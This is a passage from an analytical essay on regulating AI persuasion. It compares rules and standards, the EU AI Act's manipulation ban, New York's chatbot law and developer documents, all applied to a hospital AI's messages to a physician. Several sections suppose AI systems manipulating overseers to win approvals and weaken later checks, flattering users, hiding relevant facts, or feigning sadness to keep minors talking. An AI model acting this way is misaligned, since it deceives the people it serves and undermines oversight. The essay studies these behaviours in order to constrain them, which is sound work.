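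That benefit is partly lost when the standard applies to an AI system. The system's reasoning about fairness is useful to the hospital only if it leads to better messages, and it doesn't obviously improve anyone's character or citizenship. But the developer's staff are citizens, and they might be more likely to keep asking whether their system treats physicians fairly if they have to apply a standard than if they can follow a checklist. Shiffrin also accepts that a sudden or occasional switch to standards could work badly for people who depend on rules. A developer might have the same trouble if it trained a model mostly on fixed prohibitions and then expected good judgement in unlisted cases.

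A legislature has to publish a law and hope that drivers learn it, but a developer can train a model to follow a standard before it talks to anyone. If the model is trained on thousands of messages that reviewers have already judged, it does not have to work out what the standard means afresh in each conversation. A new ruling could reach every copy in the next update. This weakens the objection that a standard gives too little notice, as long as reviewers agree on the training examples. If they disagree, the model learns the opinions of whichever reviewers the developer hired and repeats their mistakes in every hospital that uses it.

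### Staying well inside the line

A supporter of the ban may reply that a blurred line is harmless because an AI system can keep well away from it. For example, an AI that is unsure whether a story is too vivid can tell it plainly or leave it out. This caution could make an imprecise ban workable, since reviewers would have few borderline messages to judge and the AI would rarely have to predict how they would judge one.

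How wide the margin should be depends on what the AI gives up. Clermont thinks that the best test for a preliminary injunction, a court order made before a full trial, is whether wrongly refusing it would have higher expected costs than wrongly granting it. The same comparison works for a message. Let p be the chance that the message breaks the ban, let a violation cost 1, and let wrongly holding back an acceptable message cost b. The AI should hold the message back if:

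p > b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.10, the AI should hold back any message with more than about a 9% chance of breaking the ban, which is a wide margin. If b is 1, it should hold back only messages that are more likely than not to break the ban, which leaves no margin. The listener loses little if the AI says less out of caution in a restaurant recommendation or an advertisement, but much more if it does so in a warning about deaths.

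An AI that holds back a story can still give the warning by sending message A. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 hospitals each receive a warning about one death a year, and that 50% of physicians accept the plain death rates and 70% accept a vivid story, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right in 90 of the 100 cases, the stories lead physicians to accept 18 more true warnings and two more false ones. If changing drugs because of a false warning causes one death a year, the stories save 16 lives a year on balance. If the AI is right in only 50 cases, physicians accept ten more true warnings and ten more false ones, so the stories save no lives on balance.

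The argument for a margin is therefore strongest when an AI system is unreliable or when its reliability is unknown, as it is to an overseer who cannot check the AI's work. But a hospital with a good independent record of the AI's past advice would have less reason to demand restraint, and patients would die because of that restraint if plain figures failed to persuade its physicians. The calculation leaves out any loss of trust among physicians who later learn how the AI persuaded them. Including that loss would strengthen the argument for the margin.

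A margin also works only for techniques that the AI can use less of. It can make a story less vivid or a deadline less prominent, but it cannot cut back on selecting facts in the same way, because every message leaves something out. A law cannot simply require the margin either. If it ordered systems to stay "well inside" the line, the edge of the margin would become a second blurred line, and a system trained to win agreement would move up to that one instead. The margin works better as a developer's own precaution, with penalties only for messages that cross the original line.

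### Mixed designs

Few laws are pure rules or pure standards. James Wilson's *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* (1995) examines hybrids such as rules with exceptions or escape hatches, and tests that list factors for a judge to weigh. The table compares four hybrids against the three demands for a sharp line.

| Design | Do informed people agree on verdicts? | Is the verdict predictable beforehand? | Can an outsider detect a breach? |
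|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of forbidden techniques, backed by a standard | Mostly for the list, often not for the standard | Yes for the list, not reliably for the standard | For the list, if the auditor has the hospital's records |
| Presumptions and safe harbours | Yes at both ends, not in the middle | Yes for a system that stays in the safe harbour | Usually, because the developer has to justify anything outside it |
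| A strict rule where an overseer's approval is at stake | Yes, if the rule prescribes a form | Yes | Yes, if the auditor has the records |
| A ban on training for persuasive effect | Yes for explicit rewards, not for indirect ones | Yes, by the developer before training | Only with access to training records |

The hospital could combine a list of forbidden tactics with a general standard. The list would forbid false deadlines, threats, messages timed to reach a physician when exhausted, and any death rate given as a reason without the rate for the alternative drug. The standard would forbid other methods that get around the physician's judgement. The list would settle the common cases with little effort, and the standard would cover tactics the hospital had not foreseen. Each item on the list should describe something an auditor can check, such as the timing of a message against the physician's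 shifts. "Guilt appeals" would be a poor entry because it would also forbid the true statement that one more patient dies each year.

Reviewers' decisions under the general clause would gradually produce more specific rules, a process lawyers call rulification. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several areas in which the US Supreme Court chose a standard and then told lower courts not to develop rules for applying it. A regulator of AI persuasion, however, would have good reason to encourage rulification by publishing its decisions and adding settled cases to the list. Until a case is settled, it would be harsh to fine a developer over a message on which careful reviewers disagreed. The law could reserve fines for listed techniques and, for other breaches, order the developer to change the system. That would address the complaint about notice and still cover new tactics,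 although a developer could profit from a tactic until the order came.

Antitrust law has long mixed rules and standards. American courts condemn price-fixing agreements between competitors without asking whether the prices were reasonable, but they judge most other restraints under a "rule of reason", which, as Clermont notes, is really a standard. European competition law adds a safe harbour. It exempts many agreements between suppliers and buyers if neither has more than 30% of its market and the agreement avoids certain serious restrictions, such as fixing resale prices. Agreements outside the safe harbour are not necessarily illegal, but firms have to assess them individually.

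A number can also make a standard more precise without replacing it. The American Constitution forbids excessive punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Shiffrin explains that the Supreme Court has added guidance that punitive damages should typically be no more than four times the actual damages, and should exceed nine times that amount only in exceptional circumstances.

For the hospital's AI, a safe harbour might protect any message that gives the death rates for all available treatments in a fixed order and with the same denominator, along with the other facts on a published list. A story without those figures would be presumed forbidden unless the developer showed that physicians who saw it made the same choices as physicians who studied the full evidence. All other messages would fall under a standard.

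This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the party better able to produce the evidence. An outside auditor would struggle to prove that a story had distorted a physician's judgement, but a developer can run an experiment before releasing its system. The main danger is that a safe harbour protects whatever its drafters overlooked. If the list omitted side effects, an AI could mislead physicians about them and still be protected. The protection should therefore lapse when the AI has information that would probably reverse the physician's decision and leaves it out. Applying that exception requires some judgement, but on a narrower question than whether the message was manipulative.

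A strict rule could apply only when an AI system asks an overseer to approve an action, accept a finding or grant it more power. In other conversations, the AI could still comfort a grieving user or charm a bored one. Each request to an overseer would have to use a prescribed form with fields for the recommendation, the evidence, the same figures for each alternative, and the main reasons for doubt. Specifying what the AI may send leaves fewer loopholes than listing what it may not, because a new tactic is forbidden until someone changes the form to allow it.

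Wrongly blocking a true warning and missing a violation both do more harm in such decisions, so the cost model can still favor a strict rule. In the illustrative figures, the rule wrongly blocks three more messages in every 100 than the standard does and misses one fewer violation. When the stakes are high enough to make the cost of applying the law negligible, the rule is better if a missed violation is more than three times as harmful as a wrong block. That is plausible when an approval is hard to reverse, or when an AI that wins one approval improperly can use it to weaken later checks. The form still allows the plain warning, which limits the harm from blocking. If 50% of physicians would accept the figures and 70% would accept a story, blocking the story loses only 20 acceptances in 100.

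These savings disappear if the form has no place for an unusual danger. It would help to add an open field where the AI could report anything urgent, which a second person would assess under a standard. Persuasion can also begin long before the request. If an AI has flattered a physician for months, a dry form may be enough to persuade them. The hospital could apply the rule to every message the physician receives from the AI, but it would be simpler to give the decision to a reviewer who has no other contact with the system.

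The law could instead forbid developers to reward a model for changing listeners' minds. This would address the training process that makes loopholes dangerous, without requiring anyone to classify individual messages. Developers know what their training rewards, so they can tell beforehand whether they are complying, and investigators can read the code and training records. The ban would also avoid the question of whether an AI has intentions.

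A rule against optimising AI systems for persuasion would have to cover more than training. Generating several replies and picking the one most likely to persuade, as Hackenburg and Tappin's team did, has much the same effect without changing the model. Ordinary training on human approval is harder to classify, because it rewards persuasive answers as well as correct ones. Banning all such training would prohibit a basic method of making models helpful, while banning only explicit persuasion scores would still let developers train for persuasion indirectly. Drafters might permit approval ratings only when some of the raters know the correct answer, so that persuasive but wrong answers get low scores.

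The ban could also damage oversight. Debate training rewards whichever AI system convinces the judge, so a literal prohibition on rewarding persuasion would outlaw it along with training a system to sell deceptively. An exemption for debate would need conditions, such as an opponent with equal access to the evidence and regular tests of whether judges reach more true conclusions with the debate than without it. Even then, the exemption would produce models practiced at persuading people, and the hospital would still need a rule about what such a model may send to a physician.

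## How do existing laws and AI developers' documents draw the line?

Lawmakers and AI developers have already chosen among these designs. The European Union enacted a standard, New York enacted a list, and Anthropic wrote principles that its models must interpret. None of these texts was written with the hospital's AI adviser in mind, but applying them to messages A to F shows what each would allow.

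### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The official guidance on it, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, divides the article into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
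2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

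Only the first condition comes close to a rule. "Materially", "appreciably" and "significant" are matters of degree, and the guidelines repeatedly call for a case-by-case assessment. Their benchmark, taken from consumer law, is the average person who is reasonably well informed and observant. But where a system tailors its messages, an authority may instead consider the particular person who received them. That choice matters for message D, because the average physician on an ordinary day might dismiss a story that overwhelms this physician at the end of a long shift.

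The Commission doesn't read the word "purposefully" as requiring that anyone intend to manipulate. The ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they won approval from the people rating its answers. However, manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count, provided that the developer took suitable precautions against significant harm. The line between incidental and learned manipulation is unclear. If a model's training slightly favoured moving stories, a lawyer could argue for either description.

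Lawyers have also disagreed about intent. The European Commission's guidelines say that nobody needs to intend harm, and that an unintended effect on behaviour is enough. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal blog's commentary, however, reads them as requiring the developer or user to intend significant harm. That reading would let a company excuse almost any manipulation by showing that it meant well.

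The European Commission approved the draft guidelines two days after the ban took effect. According to the cover note, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who thinks a system breaks it can complain to them.

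### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission's guidelines say that the ban does not apply to "lawful persuasion", which may appeal "to reason and emotions". Persuasion is lawful if the system explains its objectives and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information and choose freely. The guidelines describe manipulation as mostly covert and say that it often exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. They add that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion tends to benefit both sides.

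These criteria sometimes conflict. Janice's father, who frightens her into cancelling her trip, is open about what he is doing and believes it is for her good, but he puts her under heavy pressure. The guidelines cover some cases like this. Under them, a technique can be manipulative even when people notice it, if they cannot control or resist its effect. An authority would then have to find out whether Janice could have resisted.

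The Commission's examples also show that the law is far from a ban on non-rational persuasion. The guidelines allow an app to teach a foreign language with subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. Under the guidelines, the ban also does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

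### When the AI is right, nobody is harmed

In the drug example, the AI's conclusion is true, and all six messages push the physician towards the drug that kills fewer patients. The messages therefore do not meet the fourth condition, and the EU ban does not cover them, even if the AI exploits the physician's exhaustion every week.

Suppose instead that the old drug also kills some patients after they go home, that the AI's records don't include those deaths, and that the old drug is actually more dangerous. Every statement in the six messages is still true, but patients will now die if a physician believes the AI. Message A would remain lawful because it uses no manipulative technique. Messages D and F would be at serious risk of breaking the law. The guidelines say that manipulative techniques often exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and exhaustion fits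 that description. They also list misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss other content, and they cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Messages B, C and E are harder to classify, but they would probably be lawful under the narrow interpretation that the Commission recommends.

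So the same message can be legal or illegal depending on whether the AI's conclusion is correct. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent injuries, but it gives little help to an overseer who can't check the conclusion and needs protection before anyone knows whether the AI is right.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by judging the system as a whole, since the ban covers putting a system on the market as well as individual uses. In the earlier example of an AI that was right about 90 of 100 hospitals, vivid stories saved 18 lives a year but caused two deaths that plain figures would not have. The developer could have foreseen those deaths. The stop-smoking example suggests that benefits count, although in that case the same person bears the discomfort and gets the health benefit. The guidelines don't address whether a developer may offset deaths in one hospital against lives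 saved in another.

### Two criticisms of the EU ban

One criticism is that the ban rests on an unrealistic picture of how people decide. The third condition compares what someone did with what they would otherwise have done. An investigator can make that comparison for a subliminal image by imagining the same film without it. The comparison is harder for message B, because removing one wording means substituting another, and it is unclear which of the resulting decisions the investigator should treat as undistorted.

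The guidelines also set a high bar for an "informed decision", which requires understanding the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. People rarely know all this when they choose a phone, let alone a treatment. The European Commission does cite a 2024 judgment, *Compass Banca*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may affect an average consumer's decisions. Allowing for bias makes the benchmark more realistic, but an authority then has to decide how much bias is normal before it can say that a message made it worse.

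The other criticism is that the ban covers too little. It requires a harmful decision, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that used one-sided facts to shift thousands of people's views on a tax, because no identifiable person would suffer significant harm. The guidelines mention broader social harms, but mainly as harms that can add to those suffered by individuals or groups. They also exclude from the ban a companion chatbot that imitates human feeling to keep people talking, as long as it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

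Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. The directive on unfair commercial practices, for example, doesn't require significant harm. But it protects consumers from businesses, and a physician choosing a drug for a hospital isn't acting as a consumer. Article 5 is also narrow partly on purpose. If a fine of 7% of turnover applied to every exaggerated advertisement, companies would have good reason to avoid using AI for any persuasion, even about true and useful things.

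### New York's twelve features

New York took almost the opposite approach. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that chatbot operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Operators may provide them to adults only after checking their age by an approved method. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, operators can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

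The law applies whether or not a feature harmed anyone, changed anyone's mind or was meant to do either. This removes the hardest parts of the European test. Some of the twelve features concern content that almost nobody defends, such as outputs that promote suicide or describe sexually explicit conduct. Others concern persuasion and emotional attachment, and some of these require much more judgement than others.

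| What the chatbot may not do | What a reviewer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Little in most cases, though "I'm sorry to hear that" is a possible exception |
| Use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | What counts as personal, and when a session ends |
| Present "personal opinions or emotional appeals" as its own | Whether a recommendation is an opinion, and whether a sad fact is an appeal |
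| Engage in "flattery or sycophancy" | Whether the praise was deserved |
| Encourage the user to keep conversations secret or not to seek help | Little in most cases |
| Put user engagement above its safety guardrails | What the guardrails were, and whether engagement overrode them |

The list therefore removes the need for some judgements, but others are still needed to apply its terms. "Flattery" is the clearest example. If a chatbot calls a student's essay excellent, a reviewer has to read the essay to know whether this is flattery or an accurate assessment. The law defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy".

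The first version of the bill was precise but too broad. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), introduced in January, would have stopped chatbots from describing themselves with pronouns such as "I", "my" and "me". Software could have enforced this rule with little more than a word search, but the rule would have banned "I don't know" as well as "I missed you". The signed law omits the rule.

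The January bill also prohibited flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety. The signed law omits that condition, so it covers much more harmless praise. It is easier to apply in one respect, because a reviewer no longer has to decide whether safety suffered.

The January bill would also have let injured people sue. Under the final law, the attorney general enforces the ban, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and can extend it by regulation to other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The attorney general's office will therefore do much to settle what the undefined words mean, through its regulations and choice of cases.

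### How the list treats the six messages

The New York law would not cover the hospital's adviser, because it exempts systems that a business uses internally. But unless an exemption applies, it would cover a general-purpose chatbot that a 16-year-old patient asks about the new drug, even though nobody designed the chatbot as a companion. The law covers any non-exempt generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language.

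Messages A, B, E and F would pass. Whether messages C and D pass depends on how the law's ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals" is read. On a broad reading, the ban covers any story told to arouse fear. On a narrow reading, it covers only the chatbot's own appeals, such as "I would be heartbroken if you took that drug", and allows a factual account of a patient's death. The law doesn't mention tiredness, so message D is no more likely to be forbidden than message C.

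The results for A and F are stranger. If the chatbot gave both death rates and added "in my opinion, the old drug is safer", it might break the law, because it would be offering a personal opinion. But it could give the five deaths on the new drug, leave out the four on the old one, and comply. The clause on deception covers only deception about the chatbot being a machine, unless the attorney general adds other deceptive features later. The list was written to keep children from treating software as a friend, and it does little to prevent them from being misled about facts.

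### Supporters and critics

The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with the attorney general's office and the campaign group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The announcement refers to tragic outcomes linked to companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of conversations with ChatGPT.

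Supporters also had in mind chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes a memo by the bill's sponsor about this kind of emotional manipulation. The appeal to guilt fails even the factual part of the test for emotional appeals if the chatbot isn't sad. A flat prohibition on this tactic is easy to justify because it blocks hardly any true warnings.

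Critics focus on the cases around that core. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in the AP story, which ABC News carried as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In the same story, Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calls the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. Both may be right, since companies' uncertainty about how far a law reaches can make its protection stronger.

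Brinsa repeats two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. In one, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or forbidden flattery, and it may also imply an emotion. In the other, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The twelve-hour limit may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. This limit is one of the most precise parts of the list, but also the part that most plainly blocks a true warning.

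Industry groups object more broadly. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vagueness raises First Amendment concerns. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected similarly to an earlier version, arguing that tools such as reading and language-learning apps don't pose the risks of companion chatbots. The final law exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance only if they cannot answer questions on other subjects, so this exemption doesn't cover general assistants.

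The governor's press release describes the law as narrower than its text. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that the release groups the features under six headings and leaves out flattery, personal opinions and engagement. These omitted categories are among the most likely to cause disputes.

It is also unclear what counts as one violation. The law covers design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation, and doesn't clearly require a pattern. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages a day to minors and flatters them in 1 of every 10,000. If each flattering message were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. If the design feature as a whole were one violation, the maximum might be $25,000. A cautious company would keep its chatbot from saying anything resembling praise. Missing a compliment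 would do a child little harm, but the same caution about memory could do much more harm to a child with an allergy if the chatbot didn't remember it.

California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that, according to Brinsa, generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, and adds risk assessments and independent audits. A company there can defend itself by showing that it took care, but in New York that is no defence if the chatbot's output breaks the law. California's approach tolerates occasional mistakes and leaves courts to decide what is "reasonable", a judgement they at least have long experience of making.

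### Anthropic's constitution

Developers address their documents to the AI system itself, so they can ask it to consider things that no inspector could check. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that the models may not always live up to it. The document applies to the general-access models and doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models.

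The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 comes closer than either law to a ban on non-rational persuasion. It tells Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant, and it forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is trying to influence them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign, which is half of the disclosure test. It also counts creating a false impression through selective emphasis as deception.

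This text forbids message D because it exploits exhaustion, and message F because it misleads by omission, whether or not the AI's conclusion is right. It allows message A, and also message E if the AI offers it as evidence. Message C's status depends on how strictly one reads "relevant", and message B's on whether the AI chose its wording to exploit the physician's bias.

"Accurate and relevant" omits proportion, the third part of the test for emotional appeals. Even if "accurate" covers proportion, on the theory that terror is an inaccurate response to a small risk, Claude still has to decide in each conversation how much fear one death a year deserves.

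This is intentional. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations, though it accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear rules, although its definitions and examples make those principles somewhat more specific.

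Anthropic uses bright lines, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes behaviours. *Claude's new constitution* explains that such rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but that a model may apply them badly in unforeseen situations. The January 2026 list covers acts such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties or to seize illegitimate power on a vast scale, but it does not include manipulation. A model that manipulated a physician would therefore violate its principles but would not break a hard constraint, unless the manipulation was part of an act on the list.

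Anthropic's reasons for using rules arguably apply to some persuasion. Its constitution says clear rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". The first condition applies when an AI asks an overseer to approve something irreversible. The second may well apply too if the AI's training rewarded it for getting approval.

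Adding "never manipulate" to the hard constraints would achieve little, because the experts and laypeople in DeepMind's study disagreed about difficult cases. A narrower constraint would be easier to test, such as never telling an overseer the death rate for one option without also giving the rate for the other.

### Agendas and capabilities

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, draws the line according to the speaker's purpose. Its 2025 versions forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and count psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. Message F hides a relevant fact. But if the hospital told the AI to reduce deaths, the message would arguably serve the hospital's agenda rather than the AI's own. The reason to include the missing figure would then have to come from the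 document's other principles, such as those on honesty.

An agenda is also hard to detect. An evaluator can give a model a hidden goal and test whether the model pursues it, but a tendency that emerged in training may not look like a goal. The European guidelines avoid this difficulty by focusing on effects, and the New York law by focusing on outputs.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a plausible result. Reaching the threshold calls for closer assessment and stronger safeguards, but the framework doesn't classify messages.

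A threshold of this kind depends on efficacy, so evaluators can run experiments on belief change without settling which messages are rational. But a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a particular message is acceptable, and none of messages A to F would trigger it. The meaning of "manipulative" also still matters in borderline cases. A model that changed many minds with accurate evidence would score highly on efficacy, and someone would have to decide whether the company was worried about that ability.

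The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to assess and reduce several risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It includes changes in belief, which Article 5 of the Act covers only when they lead to a harmful decision.

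The code lists persuasion, alongside deception and personalised targeting, as a means of such distortion, so a campaign built on evidence and argument could still count. This looks sensible given the experiments in which chatbots persuaded mostly by making large numbers of factual claims. But it means the code doesn't rely on a boundary between rational and non-rational persuasion.

### The texts compared

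None of these six texts bans non-rational persuasion as such. Anthropic's constitution comes closest, but it allows some emotional appeals. The training values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* go further by leaving emotion off the list of permitted means, but they are part of a research proposal, not rules for any widely used system.

| Text | What triggers it | Is harm or intent required? | How does it treat emotion? | Who decides? |
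|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts a decision | Significant harm, actual or likely; not intent | Lawful persuasion may appeal to it | National authorities and courts |
| New York S9051B | Any of twelve features, for minors and users of unchecked age | Neither | Bars the chatbot's "emotional appeals" | The attorney general and courts |
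| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Influence by illegitimate means, such as exploiting biases | Not harm; the AI's reasons can matter | Allows it if accurate and relevant | The model, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Steering users towards the model's own agenda | An agenda, but not harm | Bars psychological manipulation | The model, then OpenAI |
| DeepMind's threshold (2025) | A powerful ability to manipulate | A plausible route to severe harm; not intent | Has no separate test | DeepMind |
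| EU code of practice (2025) | A risk that a model enables large-scale or high-stakes distortion | A risk of harm; not intent | Has no separate test | The developer, with EU oversight |

The next table gives the likely verdicts under the three texts that can be applied most directly to single messages. The New York column covers the case where a general-purpose chatbot sends the message to a teenager.

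| Message | EU ban, AI is right | EU ban, AI is wrong | New York | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both death rates | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if it adds no opinion | Allowed |
| B: one chosen wording | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Depends on the AI's reason |
| C: one patient's true story | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | Depends on "relevant" |
| D: the story told vividly to an exhausted physician | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
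| E: other hospitals have stopped | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed as evidence |
| F: only the new drug's deaths | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Of the three texts, only Anthropic's clearly forbids messages D and F when the AI is right. It is also the only one that no outside authority enforces, so a hospital that wanted to rely on it would have to write the same terms into its contract and check the messages against its own records.
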